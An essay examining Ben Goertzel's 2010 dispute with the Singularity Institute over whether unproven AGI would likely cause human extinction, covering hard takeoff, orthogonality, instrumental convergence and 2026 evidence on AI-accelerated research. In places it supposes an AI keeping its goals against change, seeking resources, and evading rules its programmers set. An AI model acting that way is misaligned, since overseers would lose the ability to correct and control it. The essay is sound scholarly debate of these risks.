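# Ben Goertzel's rejection of the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea"

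## The 2010 post and the claim it rejects

The "Scary Idea" is Ben Goertzel's name for a belief he kept encountering among people around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American non-profit. As he understood them, they held that anyone who moves toward advanced artificial general intelligence without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel, who was trying to build such an intelligence himself, rejected the belief in a blog post of 29 October 2010, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

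Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI able to learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a person. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as playing chess or filtering email. Nobody had built an AGI by 2010, and Goertzel complained that the AI expert at a typical university would put human-level AI centuries away. He thought a well-funded team could have a childlike version running in about five years. He was an AI developer himself, and a biography from about 2008, UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, describes him as running two companies, Novamente and Biomind, and originating OpenCog, an open-source AI project.

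SIAI's best-known thinker was its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the science journalist John Horgan calls "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence" in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The central aim of the institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the term for AI systems that benefit humans and don't harm them, once those systems are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky thought an AI might quickly improve itself far beyond the human level, so the requirement had to hold however advanced the AI became. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false.

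SIAI itself wanted to build an AGI eventually. In February 2011 it told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it was still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project, which could cost several million dollars once the right team existed.

### Goertzel and SIAI before the post

The two men had been arguing for a decade by then. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, a New York company where Goertzel was chief technology officer and had a team of about 45 working on AGI. Goertzel recalls in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that Yudkowsky came to persuade the company perhaps to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. He also recalls that Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to create his own AGI.

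Evidence from the time better fits the milder half of that memory. In an October 2000 mailing-list message on "friendly AI" research, Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel pictured a Friendly AI whose intelligence would rise slowly, inside an ordinary human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least to get him to "overdesign for that scenario". That was a request for a more careful design, not a halt. By his own account, Yudkowsky had not yet halted his own plans. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his earlier AI proposals and concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else. He says he should have followed the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

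Goertzel was never simply complacent. In January 2001 he wrote in his online journal, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, that he expected the first AIs able to replicate without human help to want their offspring to be Friendly too, but he "sort of" doubted that this would still hold 99 generations later. A few months later he supplied a blurb for the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

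Goertzel began working with SIAI in 2008. SIAI and Novamente provided the seed money for OpenCog, which began as code that programmers extracted from Novamente's proprietary system. *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki, credits SIAI mainly with funding and Novamente mainly with staff. It also records that in January 2008 SIAI began paying for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time developer, Joel Pitt. During this collaboration, Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at SIAI.

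In his 2025 essay, Goertzel dates that job (as "Head of Research") to the "early aughts", which looks like a slip. In his 2010 account, written a couple of years after the events, he ties the title to the OpenCog funding. The UMBC biography, written between the 2008 and 2009 AGI conferences, lists it as his current post.

A Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, described him as overseeing SIAI's research division. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he had never directed anything there except OpenCog, and that other people ran the rest. I would trust his own account because it is less flattering to him. It also means that he had never led the institute's Friendly AI programme, so he did not abandon it in 2010.

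The arrangement faded after Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as leader of SIAI. SIAI decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and after a while Goertzel gave up the title. There was no public break. In October 2010 he was still an adviser to SIAI, and Vassar sat on the board of Humanity+, a futurist organisation that Goertzel chaired. Goertzel also praised SIAI's Singularity Summits, where he had spoken. A later biography at the Brain Preservation Foundation lists him as an adviser to the institute under its new name.

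### The quarrel in the comments

A request for funding prompted the post. On 10 October 2010 Goertzel published *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, in which he announced that he and his colleagues had nearly finished a 900-page book on how to build an AGI but lacked funding. He wanted 33 people for five years, which would cost about $25 million in the United States or perhaps $10 million elsewhere. He expected the result to be an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the general intelligence of a small child.

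One anonymous commenter was glad that Goertzel didn't have the money, because the Friendly AI problem was still unsolved. Another, possibly the same person, told him that the first AGI had to be "exactly right" or the future was lost, and later hoped, with apologies, that he would change his mind or fail. Goertzel answered that he had asked Yudkowsky, Vassar and Anna Salamon, also of SIAI, for a detailed argument that an AGI without provable Friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity. He said that none of them had ever given him one or told him where to find one.

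A commenter called nick012000 argued that even if Goertzel was 99.9% sure that Yudkowsky was wrong, the remaining 0.1% chance of killing six billion people amounted to six million expected deaths. The commenter concluded that going ahead was morally equivalent to committing the Holocaust.

Goertzel quoted a version of this line in the Scary Idea post as an "amusing/alarming" sample of what he had been hearing, adding that its writer was probably not directly affiliated with SIAI. He also wrote that SIAI-influenced people had "swamped" his comments, which is a bit strong. Only a few commenters in the thread stress the danger, and many others complain about OpenCog's code or suggest ways for him to get rich. But he was also getting similar private emails, and he wrote the post because other emails asked him to set out his views on SIAI properly.

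The Holocaust comment is an odd example of the Scary Idea, because it doesn't depend on that idea. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand does not think disaster is highly likely. The comment's argument is that even a small chance of disaster may be too much when the loss would be enormous. Goertzel complained in the thread that SIAI's sympathisers always begin with near-certain doom and, when pressed, fall back on "you're not sure that it won't happen", which is "something totally different". He was right that the two claims differ, but this also means that showing doom is unlikely doesn't answer someone who was only ever worried about a small chance of it.

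### The exact claim

Goertzel gives two versions of the Scary Idea. The rough version is that if he or a rival succeeded in building an advanced AGI, it would be "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". Taken alone, this would also count against SIAI's own ambitions. The fuller version limits the danger to progressing toward advanced AGI without a design for a "provably non-dangerous" one, or something closely analogous, which he says SIAI people often call Friendly AI.

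The word "involuntary" matters because Goertzel hopes that people who want to will one day turn themselves into something more than human, and he would like to do it himself. He objects to forcing anyone to change, and he wants the old sort of human to continue for as long as some people prefer it.

Goertzel found "provably" vague. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, so he guessed that provable safety meant safety that follows mathematically from assumptions some responsible party finds reasonable. Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of Friendly AI concerns how a system behaves and doesn't mention proof, so when Goertzel equates Friendly AI with provable safety, he is giving his own reading of what the community had come to want.

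The claim depends mostly on the phrase "highly likely", which becomes "almost sure to kill us all" later in the same post. In the comment thread, SIAI people are said to claim that doom is more than 99% certain. A 70% chance of extinction would satisfy the formal definition but fall well short of these later versions. Looking back in 2025, Goertzel described his main complaint as the leap from "AGI might kill everyone" to "AGI will almost certainly kill everyone", which uses the stronger wording and omits the condition about proof.

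Goertzel does not attribute his formulation of the Scary Idea to anyone in particular. He says that many people had worded it in many ways, and that he was trying to be fair without annoying too many of them. He thought the version Salamon gave to his summer class was "less exaggerated and more reasonable". The closest statement by Yudkowsky himself is in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where he describes safe designs as a small target in a large search space and says that people who press on in ignorance are hoping to win a lottery. He gives no percentage and does not demand a formal proof. Still, someone who believed the essay would expect an AGI project like Goertzel's to end very badly if it worked, so the label "Scary Idea" does not seem unfair to me.

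Goertzel agrees in the post that AGI carries significant risks. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he also agrees that it is a potential existential risk, meaning that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity, though he thinks the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI. He calls the ethics of AGI "a Very Important Problem", and he has a more immediate fear that malicious people will use early AGIs for mass destruction. He can hold all these views and still reject the Scary Idea, because a catastrophe can be possible and worth years of study without being likely. His reasons for doubting that it is likely concern four premises, which he assembled himself because he found no written argument that connected them.

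Goertzel also wrote that Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil all knew SIAI's views and did not accept the Scary Idea. He cited nothing to support this. By 2025 he no longer counted Bostrom as an ally. He described Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an "influential anti-AGI work" and said Yudkowsky had aired every idea in it first.

### What would follow if it were true

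Goertzel reasoned that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should not work on practical AGI projects or publish papers on how to build AGI systems, since somebody else might use those papers. He thought they should instead look for a design that they can prove in advance to be safe. He said this was why SIAI's own researchers were doing no practical AGI work. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his essay that, in this field, admitting you aren't ready to write code makes your status drop "like a depleted uranium balloon".

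Abstaining might not help, because other people may carry on. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised this in the comments under the essay. He expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that your plan ends well. Yudkowsky had anticipated the worry in the essay. He suspected that AGI researchers readily fear a rival getting there first but struggle to believe that they could make the fatal mistake themselves.

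Goertzel called the Scary Idea potentially harmful and said he was glad that so few people believed it. Much of his case was about the harm done by waiting, since people die every day of diseases that an AGI could help to cure. If building an unproven AGI amounts to the Holocaust, he wrote, then by the same logic "you're killing my grandma" by refusing to build a beneficial one. He also suspected that unaided human minds could not cope with the other technologies they were inventing, and that AGI might be the best protection against people who would misuse them. He did not expect humanity to stop technological progress voluntarily.

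Joel, an OpenCog developer, had already quantified this in a comment on the October thread. He wrote that around 50 million people die each year, so an AI that could prevent even half of those deaths would be worth nick012000's one-in-a-thousand risk. On those figures he is right, because the risk amounts to six million expected deaths, and the AI would save that many lives in about three months.

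But the same calculation favors waiting if the chance of disaster is high enough. Suppose that ten more years of safety work would remove the danger. Waiting would then mean 250 million deaths that AGI could have prevented, about 4% of six billion people, so waiting saves more lives whenever the chance of extinction is above roughly 4%. Even that figure assumes an AGI that could start curing people today, while Goertzel was proposing a toddler-level AGI in five years. The threshold is far lower if we also count the people who would never be born, whom nick012000 had explicitly left out. So the grandmother argument shows how many lives caution would lose if the Scary Idea is false, but it can't refute the idea.

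Goertzel and his critics disagreed less about the benefits of AGI than their slogans suggest. When Goertzel wrote in the thread that some other technology would ruin humanity unless a beneficial "AGI Nanny" watched over it, the anonymous critic who had told him to get it exactly right said he was "in complete agreement". But the critic wanted the theory of Friendly AI finished before anyone ran such a system, and Goertzel did not believe anyone could finish the theory without building some of these systems first.

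## The argument for the Scary Idea, premise by premise

Goertzel's post lists four premises behind the Scary Idea, drawn from what he had heard and read from people around SIAI. He stressed that the wording was his own and that he was not quoting anyone:

1. A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would almost never be friendly to humans. It might simply ignore them and put their molecules to some other use.
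2. Human value is complex and fragile. An AGI with roughly human values may therefore not be good enough, and is likely to drift quickly into having little or no respect for what humans value.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely: the AGI improves itself again and again, and its intelligence grows massively. People would have little hope of stopping this.
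4. A hard takeoff very probably ends with an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist, unless it started from a design proved to be Friendly.

Goertzel agreed that the Scary Idea makes sense if you grant all these premises. He found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible" and agreed much less with the rest. The argument has two steps: a hard takeoff happens, and it then ends badly. The claims about random minds and fragile values support the second step.

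### Random minds

Goertzel had one doubt about the random-mind claim even on its own terms. He thought enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would make a mind reluctant to squash other beings. He wasn't confident of this or of its opposite. The question later became a dispute over Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

On LessWrong, a forum built around Yudkowsky's writing, commenters discussing Goertzel's post debated whether an AGI might spare humans out of self-interest. One appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything still gains by trading, because they can't do everything at once. Others replied that the principle compares trading with people to leaving them alone, and doesn't cover an AGI that could take people apart and build something more productive from the material. Dealing with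 slow-thinking humans might also take the AGI more effort than doing the job itself.

Goertzel's main objection was that nobody is proposing to build a random mind. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written exchange with SIAI's executive director Luke Muehlhauser, he recalled making this point to Anna Salamon when she gave a guest lecture in 2010 in a class on the Singularity that he and his father taught at Rutgers University. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers had carefully based it on an explicit theory of Friendliness. He asked why, and she answered that a random mind was unlikely to be Friendly.

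Goertzel answered that he wanted to build a mind with Friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it in a caring way and integrate it into society. Salamon then fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and that the stakes called for great care. Goertzel said he'd had much the same argument with Yudkowsky, Vassar and several others from the institute.

This is one side's paraphrase from two years later. It is also slightly at odds with his 2010 description of the version Salamon gave his summer class as less exaggerated than the usual one. He may have meant the position she ended up defending.

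The objection is sound. As a software developer pointed out in a later LessWrong discussion, almost every random string of computer code crashes, but that tells you very little about programs people write on purpose. The random-mind claim does show that friendliness is unlikely to arise by luck, so someone has to put it there. Kaj Sotala, who worked for SIAI, accepted Goertzel's complaint and tried to supply a better argument. In *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012), he argues that even the AGI Goertzel described, with its caring upbringing, would have a very large chance of turning out unfriendly.

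### Fragile values

Goertzel agreed with Yudkowsky that human value is complex, and added that it is fuzzy and always shifting. But he doubted that it was fragile, because it has changed throughout history, takes many forms, and has survived. He expected it to keep changing alongside AGI.

A LessWrong commenter objected that Goertzel had misstated the premise. The main worry, the commenter said, was that getting roughly human values into a machine in the first place is very hard, not that an AGI would start with those values and then drift away from them. Part of the worry was that most AGI programmers underestimate the difficulty and use hacky solutions.

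That reply seems right, and Goertzel can't find much support against it in history, because every change in human values so far took place in human brains, which share a great deal of machinery for learning and feeling. Sotala explains in the draft why this shared machinery might matter. Human behavior is compatible with many models of what people mean by a concept, and people settle on similar ones because they have similar built-in habits of generalising. An AGI without those habits would probably learn something slightly different. Sotala suggested that even an AGI with most of its concepts right might destroy humanity because it had a different concept of time.

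A critic of the draft doubted that a far more intelligent system would misread an instruction to make people happy, since even Google Maps, which has no deep understanding of human wishes, takes you to McDonald's when you ask for McDonald's. Sotala answered that an AGI's programming is what drives it. The AGI doesn't read that programming as an instruction and then work out what the author meant. Similarly, people who learn why evolution gave them hunger still get hungry. This answers the idea that intelligence alone would fix the problem, but it doesn't show that designers will fail to build in the right drives.

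### Hard takeoff

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but said he couldn't confidently estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that point to be somewhat gradual. He took the possibility of an intelligence explosion after that point seriously, and by 2012 he had written an article called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable". So his disagreement with SIAI was largely about how much warning people would get.

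One counterargument is that the hard part of AGI may come at the beginning. A commenter on *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), a LessWrong reply to Goertzel, suggested that researchers picture a huge, well-funded project because the remaining problems look so daunting. The first AGI might instead come from a few people in a basement who stumble on the last missing insight, after which everything gets easier. Others answered that a first prototype usually accomplishes little and needs decades of improvement. But AGI may not follow that pattern, because an AGI, unlike an aeroplane, might be able to design its own successor.

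Robin Hanson (2010), in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, was also sceptical that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. He did expect the world economy to speed up greatly and suddenly, with machines supplying most of the intelligence.

There is now some evidence about whether AI speeds up AI research. Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80%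 of the current acceleration.

The uncertainty is large. METR's main measurement gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

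Google DeepMind, a rival lab, had reached a different conclusion about itself in October, when Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work with humans still involved. But on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, gave recursive self-improvement much of the credit for its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

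The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than an AI rebuilding itself alone. Still, it is hard to see how AI could be a major factor in progress without significantly speeding it up. Both statements are the company's claims about itself, whereas METR is at least an outsider.

A lab working at double speed makes two years of progress in one year, which isn't a hard takeoff because people still have time to notice and argue about it. The danger comes if the acceleration compounds. Suppose, for illustration, that research now runs at twice its old speed, and that every two years' worth of progress at the old speed doubles the speed again. The next two years' worth takes one year, the following two take six months, then three months, and the whole infinite series takes two years. But if research gets harder, so that each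 doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a full year. The speed still grows exponentially, but without the sudden explosion.

Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration in AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period. This makes a fast takeoff more plausible than it looked in 2010. But Goertzel's expectation that people would see it coming has held up so far, since the acceleration is happening at well-known companies and outsiders are trying to measure it.

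### What a takeoff would lead to

Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how likely a hard takeoff was to end well if it started from an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He suspected the answer depended on many features of the AGI, which researchers would identify over years and decades by experimenting with early systems. He withheld judgement and thought SIAI should have done the same.

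His critics doubted that experiments would be enough. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that ordinary software nearly always has bugs in the parts nobody has tested. The commenter argued that if nobody has tested what a self-improving AGI does after it becomes vastly more intelligent, we should expect bugs there too, including in the part meant to keep it from killing everyone. Another commenter asked whether the machine could fix its own bugs. The first replied that its bug-fixing ability might also have bugs, and that the machine might not agree with its makers about what a bug is.

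Sotala added that people might be unable to read an AGI's concepts directly and would have to infer them from its behavior. An AGI could then seem Friendly without being so, and there would be no safe way to test it.

These are good reasons for caution, but they don't establish "highly likely". If you can't tell whether an AGI is friendly, you can't conclude that it's unfriendly. Sotala needed the further claim that subtle differences between human and AGI concepts are unavoidable and quickly lead to drastic results, which is the least secure part of his case. Someone who accepts that claim will be frightened by any fast takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, still expects that self-improvement as rapid as METR's figures might imply would probably kill everyone.

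### Possible and likely

Goertzel's most quotable objection was that "pointing out that something scary is possible" is very different from arguing that it's likely. Some simple arithmetic helps to test this. The chance of disaster by this route is the chance of a hard takeoff multiplied by the chance of disaster if one happens:

P(disaster by this route) = P(takeoff) × P(disaster given a takeoff)

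Goertzel gave no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. If both chances are 0.9, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is high enough to count as the Scary Idea. If both are 0.5, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Disaster is then unlikely, and Goertzel is right that the Scary Idea is false, but a one-in-four chance of human extinction is still worse than the odds in a round of Russian roulette. His distinction leaves out this middle range. If both chances are 0.2, the result is 0.04, which is about the level at which ten years of successful safety work would save more lives than it lost in the earlier comparison.

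Goertzel might refuse to put a number on either chance. In a comment on the LessWrong post, he predicted that any formal version of the argument would end in a "verrrrrrry broad" spread of probabilities, which would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency. But a broad spread still has an average. If every value from 0 to 1 seems equally credible for both chances, and you treat them as independent, each averages 0.5 and their product averages 0.25. Nobody has to spread their beliefs that way, but claiming not to know the chances doesn't make the risk small.

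The formula also leaves out disasters that don't involve a hard takeoff and disasters that an AGI might prevent. A commenter who agreed with Goertzel's prediction proposed a better question. If, to almost everyone's surprise, Goertzel's design were close to producing an artificial toddler, would that raise or lower the chance of a good long-term outcome for the world?

### Did Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil agree with him?

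Goertzel had counted all three on his side, but Hanson's response supports him only in part. Hanson doubted a sudden local takeoff and thought it unlikely that a small, secretive team could constrain an AGI with a provably friendly design. But he also thought that uncontrolled competition would inevitably produce creatures whose values differ from ours and whose behavior we would dislike. In that sense he saw "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely". This troubled him less because he thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to depart from ours, and he considered a world government formed to prevent this the greater risk.

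The only evidence from the time about Bostrom's view is second-hand. A LessWrong commenter thought Bostrom put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20% if AI arrived by 2100, and the chance of AI by then near 50%. If that memory is accurate, Bostrom didn't think doom was highly likely, so Goertzel's claim was literally correct. But a 20% chance is far too high to be reassuring. Goertzel quoted nothing from Kurzweil. Kurzweil was an adviser to SIAI, but so was Goertzel, so we can't infer from that role whether Kurzweil accepted the idea.

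### The missing written argument

Goertzel also complained that SIAI had never written its argument down. He said in 2010 that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he promised to revise his post if anyone sent him a link to a clear logical argument. Some LessWrong readers found this odd, because his four premises matched what they had been reading on the site for years. But the premises were only an outline, and he wanted reasons to believe them.

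He wasn't alone in asking. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, which appeared three days after his post, called on SIAI to state its probabilities, explain how it had reached them, compare the danger with other threats to humanity, and describe what might be lost by slowing AI research. One commenter replied that nobody had the data for defensible numbers, and that rough guesses would only give opponents something to attack. The post's writer answered that a formula would be enough, because people could put in their own estimates.

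By March 2012, Goertzel still hadn't seen an argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him. He told Muehlhauser that Michael Anissimov, a long-time SIAI staff member, had promised him a rigorous write-up and hadn't delivered it. He said he would accept a careful philosophical argument instead of a mathematical one, and cited a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers on the plausibility of a Singularity as a model. He asked SIAI to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a common intuition with no rigorous argument behind it. He added that he would stop his own work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably destroy humanity.

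Muehlhauser, whom SIAI had hired only six months earlier, said, "I have the same complaint." He pointed to "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a new paper he had written with Salamon. Goertzel mostly agreed with it but objected that its strongest claim, that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything we value, was almost obvious. Muehlhauser then said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute but that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least to his satisfaction. He planned to work through the arguments and then write up clear ones for whatever he still believed. This concession largely settles the historical point in Goertzel's favor.

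Sotala's draft appeared on LessWrong later the same month. It is the closest thing to what Goertzel had asked for, with eight numbered premises and a conclusion directed at his proposal. One reader, writing as a theoretical computer scientist, complained that it numbered the paragraphs of an informal discussion without defining an AGI. Sotala later said that the institute was keeping him busy with other work and that he would return to the draft eventually.

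In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser restated the argument that a superhuman AGI would "almost certainly" pursue the wrong goals, because human wishes are complicated and easy to get wrong, and people are still confused about what they are. Goertzel replied that SIAI's reasoning supported only the claim that superhuman AGI "might plausibly kill everyone", and that anything stronger rested on intuition. He admitted that his own position had the same weakness. He felt strongly that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could rationally defend only the claim that this seemed plausible.

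Goertzel thought the symmetry favored him in practice, because a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This fairly describes how democratic societies treat most projects, but it is a weaker guide when a failed project could kill people who never agreed to take part.

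## Whether high intelligence limits what an AI will want

Goertzel and Muehlhauser spent much of their 2012 dialogue on how a mind's intelligence relates to its goals. If a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, an AGI that becomes smarter than its makers might pursue one that is incompatible with human survival. The Scary Idea is much less convincing if intelligence makes such goals rare.

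### The Mickey Mouse machine

Goertzel himself supplied the main example early in his dialogue with Muehlhauser. He had long defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and he pointed out that a system could be highly intelligent by this definition while aiming to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He used the definition in his own AGI work, but this consequence bothered him. The goal seemed stupid to him and "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he wanted an account of intelligence on which some goals are stupider than others.

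Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by the standards of Goertzel's own goals. He suggested dropping the word "stupid" and asking whether a machine with this goal and far more than human ability would decide to change it. He thought it would not, and cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Bostrom (2012) gives the reasoning in *The Superintelligent Will*: an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. The Mickey Mouse machine would foresee that it would make fewer Mickey Mouses if its goal changed, so it would have a reason to keep that goal.

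Goertzel answered in March that working out every action from an explicit goal takes a great deal of computation, so a real system probably relies partly on implicit processes that need less. These processes interact with the outside world in complicated ways. If so, the system's goals may drift as it gains experience, and Goertzel's "strong intuition" was that they would drift away from anything like Mickey Mouse. He therefore roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its goals as it learned. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but added that SIAI had no rigorous argument that a Mickey Mouse machine was possible in the real world.

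The early steps are plausible. People do a lot out of habit, and Bostrom grants that human goals drift. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to start caring about things they don't care about now. A system may also have a reason to protect its goals but fail to notice that they are changing.

The last step is much weaker, because the argument contains no reason for goals to drift toward what people find sensible. One of Bostrom's exceptions to goal protection even suggests the opposite. He says that an agent might discard part of its goals if that part takes up a lot of storage and rarely affects its decisions. A full account of what humans care about would take up more storage than a wish for Mickey Mouses.

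### Possible goals and likely goals

In April the two men turned to Bostrom's paper. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". The hedges allow for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal.

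Goertzel answered, "It may be true, but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He instead proposed an interdependency thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "in practice highly and subtly interdependent". He expected different levels of intelligence in the actual world to be "highly correlated with various probability distributions" over possible final goals.

Both theses can be true, because the first is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible and the second is about which are likely. Suppose people build a thousand superintelligences and only one wants Mickey Mouses. That machine would show that the combination is possible, and its rarity would match Goertzel's prediction. Bostrom writes in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

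Some versions of orthogonality claim more than bare possibility. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* includes a strong form, which holds that pursuing a goal for its own sake need not make a mind twisted or inefficient, or add any difficulty to its thinking beyond working out how to achieve the goal. Bostrom also went beyond possibility when he wrote that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for this, and guessed that a superintelligence with such a simple goal would soon end up with a less idiotic one.

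A LessWrong commenter thought pi was a terrible example for Goertzel to choose, since some people happily spend their lives finding patterns in its digits and building custom computers to calculate more of them. Those people have other interests, so they don't prove that a mind could care about pi alone, but they make it hard to argue that intelligent minds find pi boring. Another commenter argued that a machine knows the world only through its sensors, so an AI that was supposed to make paperclips might satisfy its goal by putting one paperclip in a box of mirrors. If this problem makes it hard to build a Mickey Mouse machine, it also makes it hard to build a machine that reliably pursues human welfare.

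The interdependency thesis is less reassuring than it sounds, because it leaves open which goals go with high intelligence. A strong correlation between intelligence and a hunger for power would satisfy it perfectly well. It also doesn't help much that any particular absurd goal is unlikely. Imagine a million possible goals that would all be fatal to humans, and suppose that a superintelligence has a one-in-two-million chance of ending up with each of them. Every one of these goals is extremely unlikely, but the chance that it ends up with one of them is

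1,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 0.5

So Goertzel needed to show that fatal goals as a whole are unlikely, and ruling out Mickey Mouse barely begins to do that.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why a silly goal might be dangerous. He argues that certain means would help an agent achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His examples are survival, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi could calculate more with more computers and none if somebody switched it off, so it might be dangerous without hating anyone.

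Goertzel accepted the first part but did not think the second followed from it. He thought this step assumed that something like natural selection would produce the agents, whereas people might engineer them carefully. He had already made a similar complaint about Omohundro's argument, which he thought worked only for a population of separate AIs competing for resources.

Muehlhauser replied that the ability to plan was enough to make an AI seek resources. An intelligent system looks for ways to achieve its goals, so it will tend to go after more resources if they would help. If its programmers added rules against this, he argued, a superhuman AGI would realise that it could achieve more by finding a way around them.

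Muehlhauser seems right that the argument does not need evolution. Bostrom's strongest example is a superintelligence that has no rivals and can spread through space with very little effort. He says agents that lack the technology, or that face equally powerful competitors, may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort.

Goertzel had a better objection to the phrase "wide range", which he called "somewhat weaselly". Something can be useful for a wide range of goals without being useful to the AGIs that people actually build. If Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals, Goertzel would have been more willing to accept the inference but would have rejected the premise. Bostrom introduces the thesis with the stronger claim that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue these means, then weakens this to "many" in the formal statement.

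Goertzel also doubted that a superhuman mind would be optimizing anything. He compared people who expect this to a dog that sees a human as an "eating and mating power". By May, Muehlhauser thought the exchange had reached diminishing returns, and he gave Goertzel the last word. Goertzel used it to admit that his own hopes for OpenCog also rested on intuition.

### The 2015 review

Three years later, Goertzel returned to the argument in *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of the same title. He pointed out that, under the laws of thermodynamics, your head could in principle reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao. Nobody worries about this, and he thought the orthogonality thesis deserved about as much attention. He also asked what share of agents Bostrom's "wide range" covered. He said it might be 90%, 1%, or 0.01%, and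 that nobody knew enough to give even a rough number.

But this uncertainty makes the chicken a bad comparison. We have very good reasons from physics to think the chicken is extremely unlikely, whereas Goertzel was saying that nobody can estimate what future AGIs will want.

He made a more important concession when he listed six beliefs he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He tended to agree that an AGI with human-friendly goals will probably stop pursuing them if it can modify itself freely. He partly agreed that a self-modifying superintelligence would most likely end up with goals that have little to do with human values. The only belief he mostly rejected was the last, that this would quite likely end the human race.

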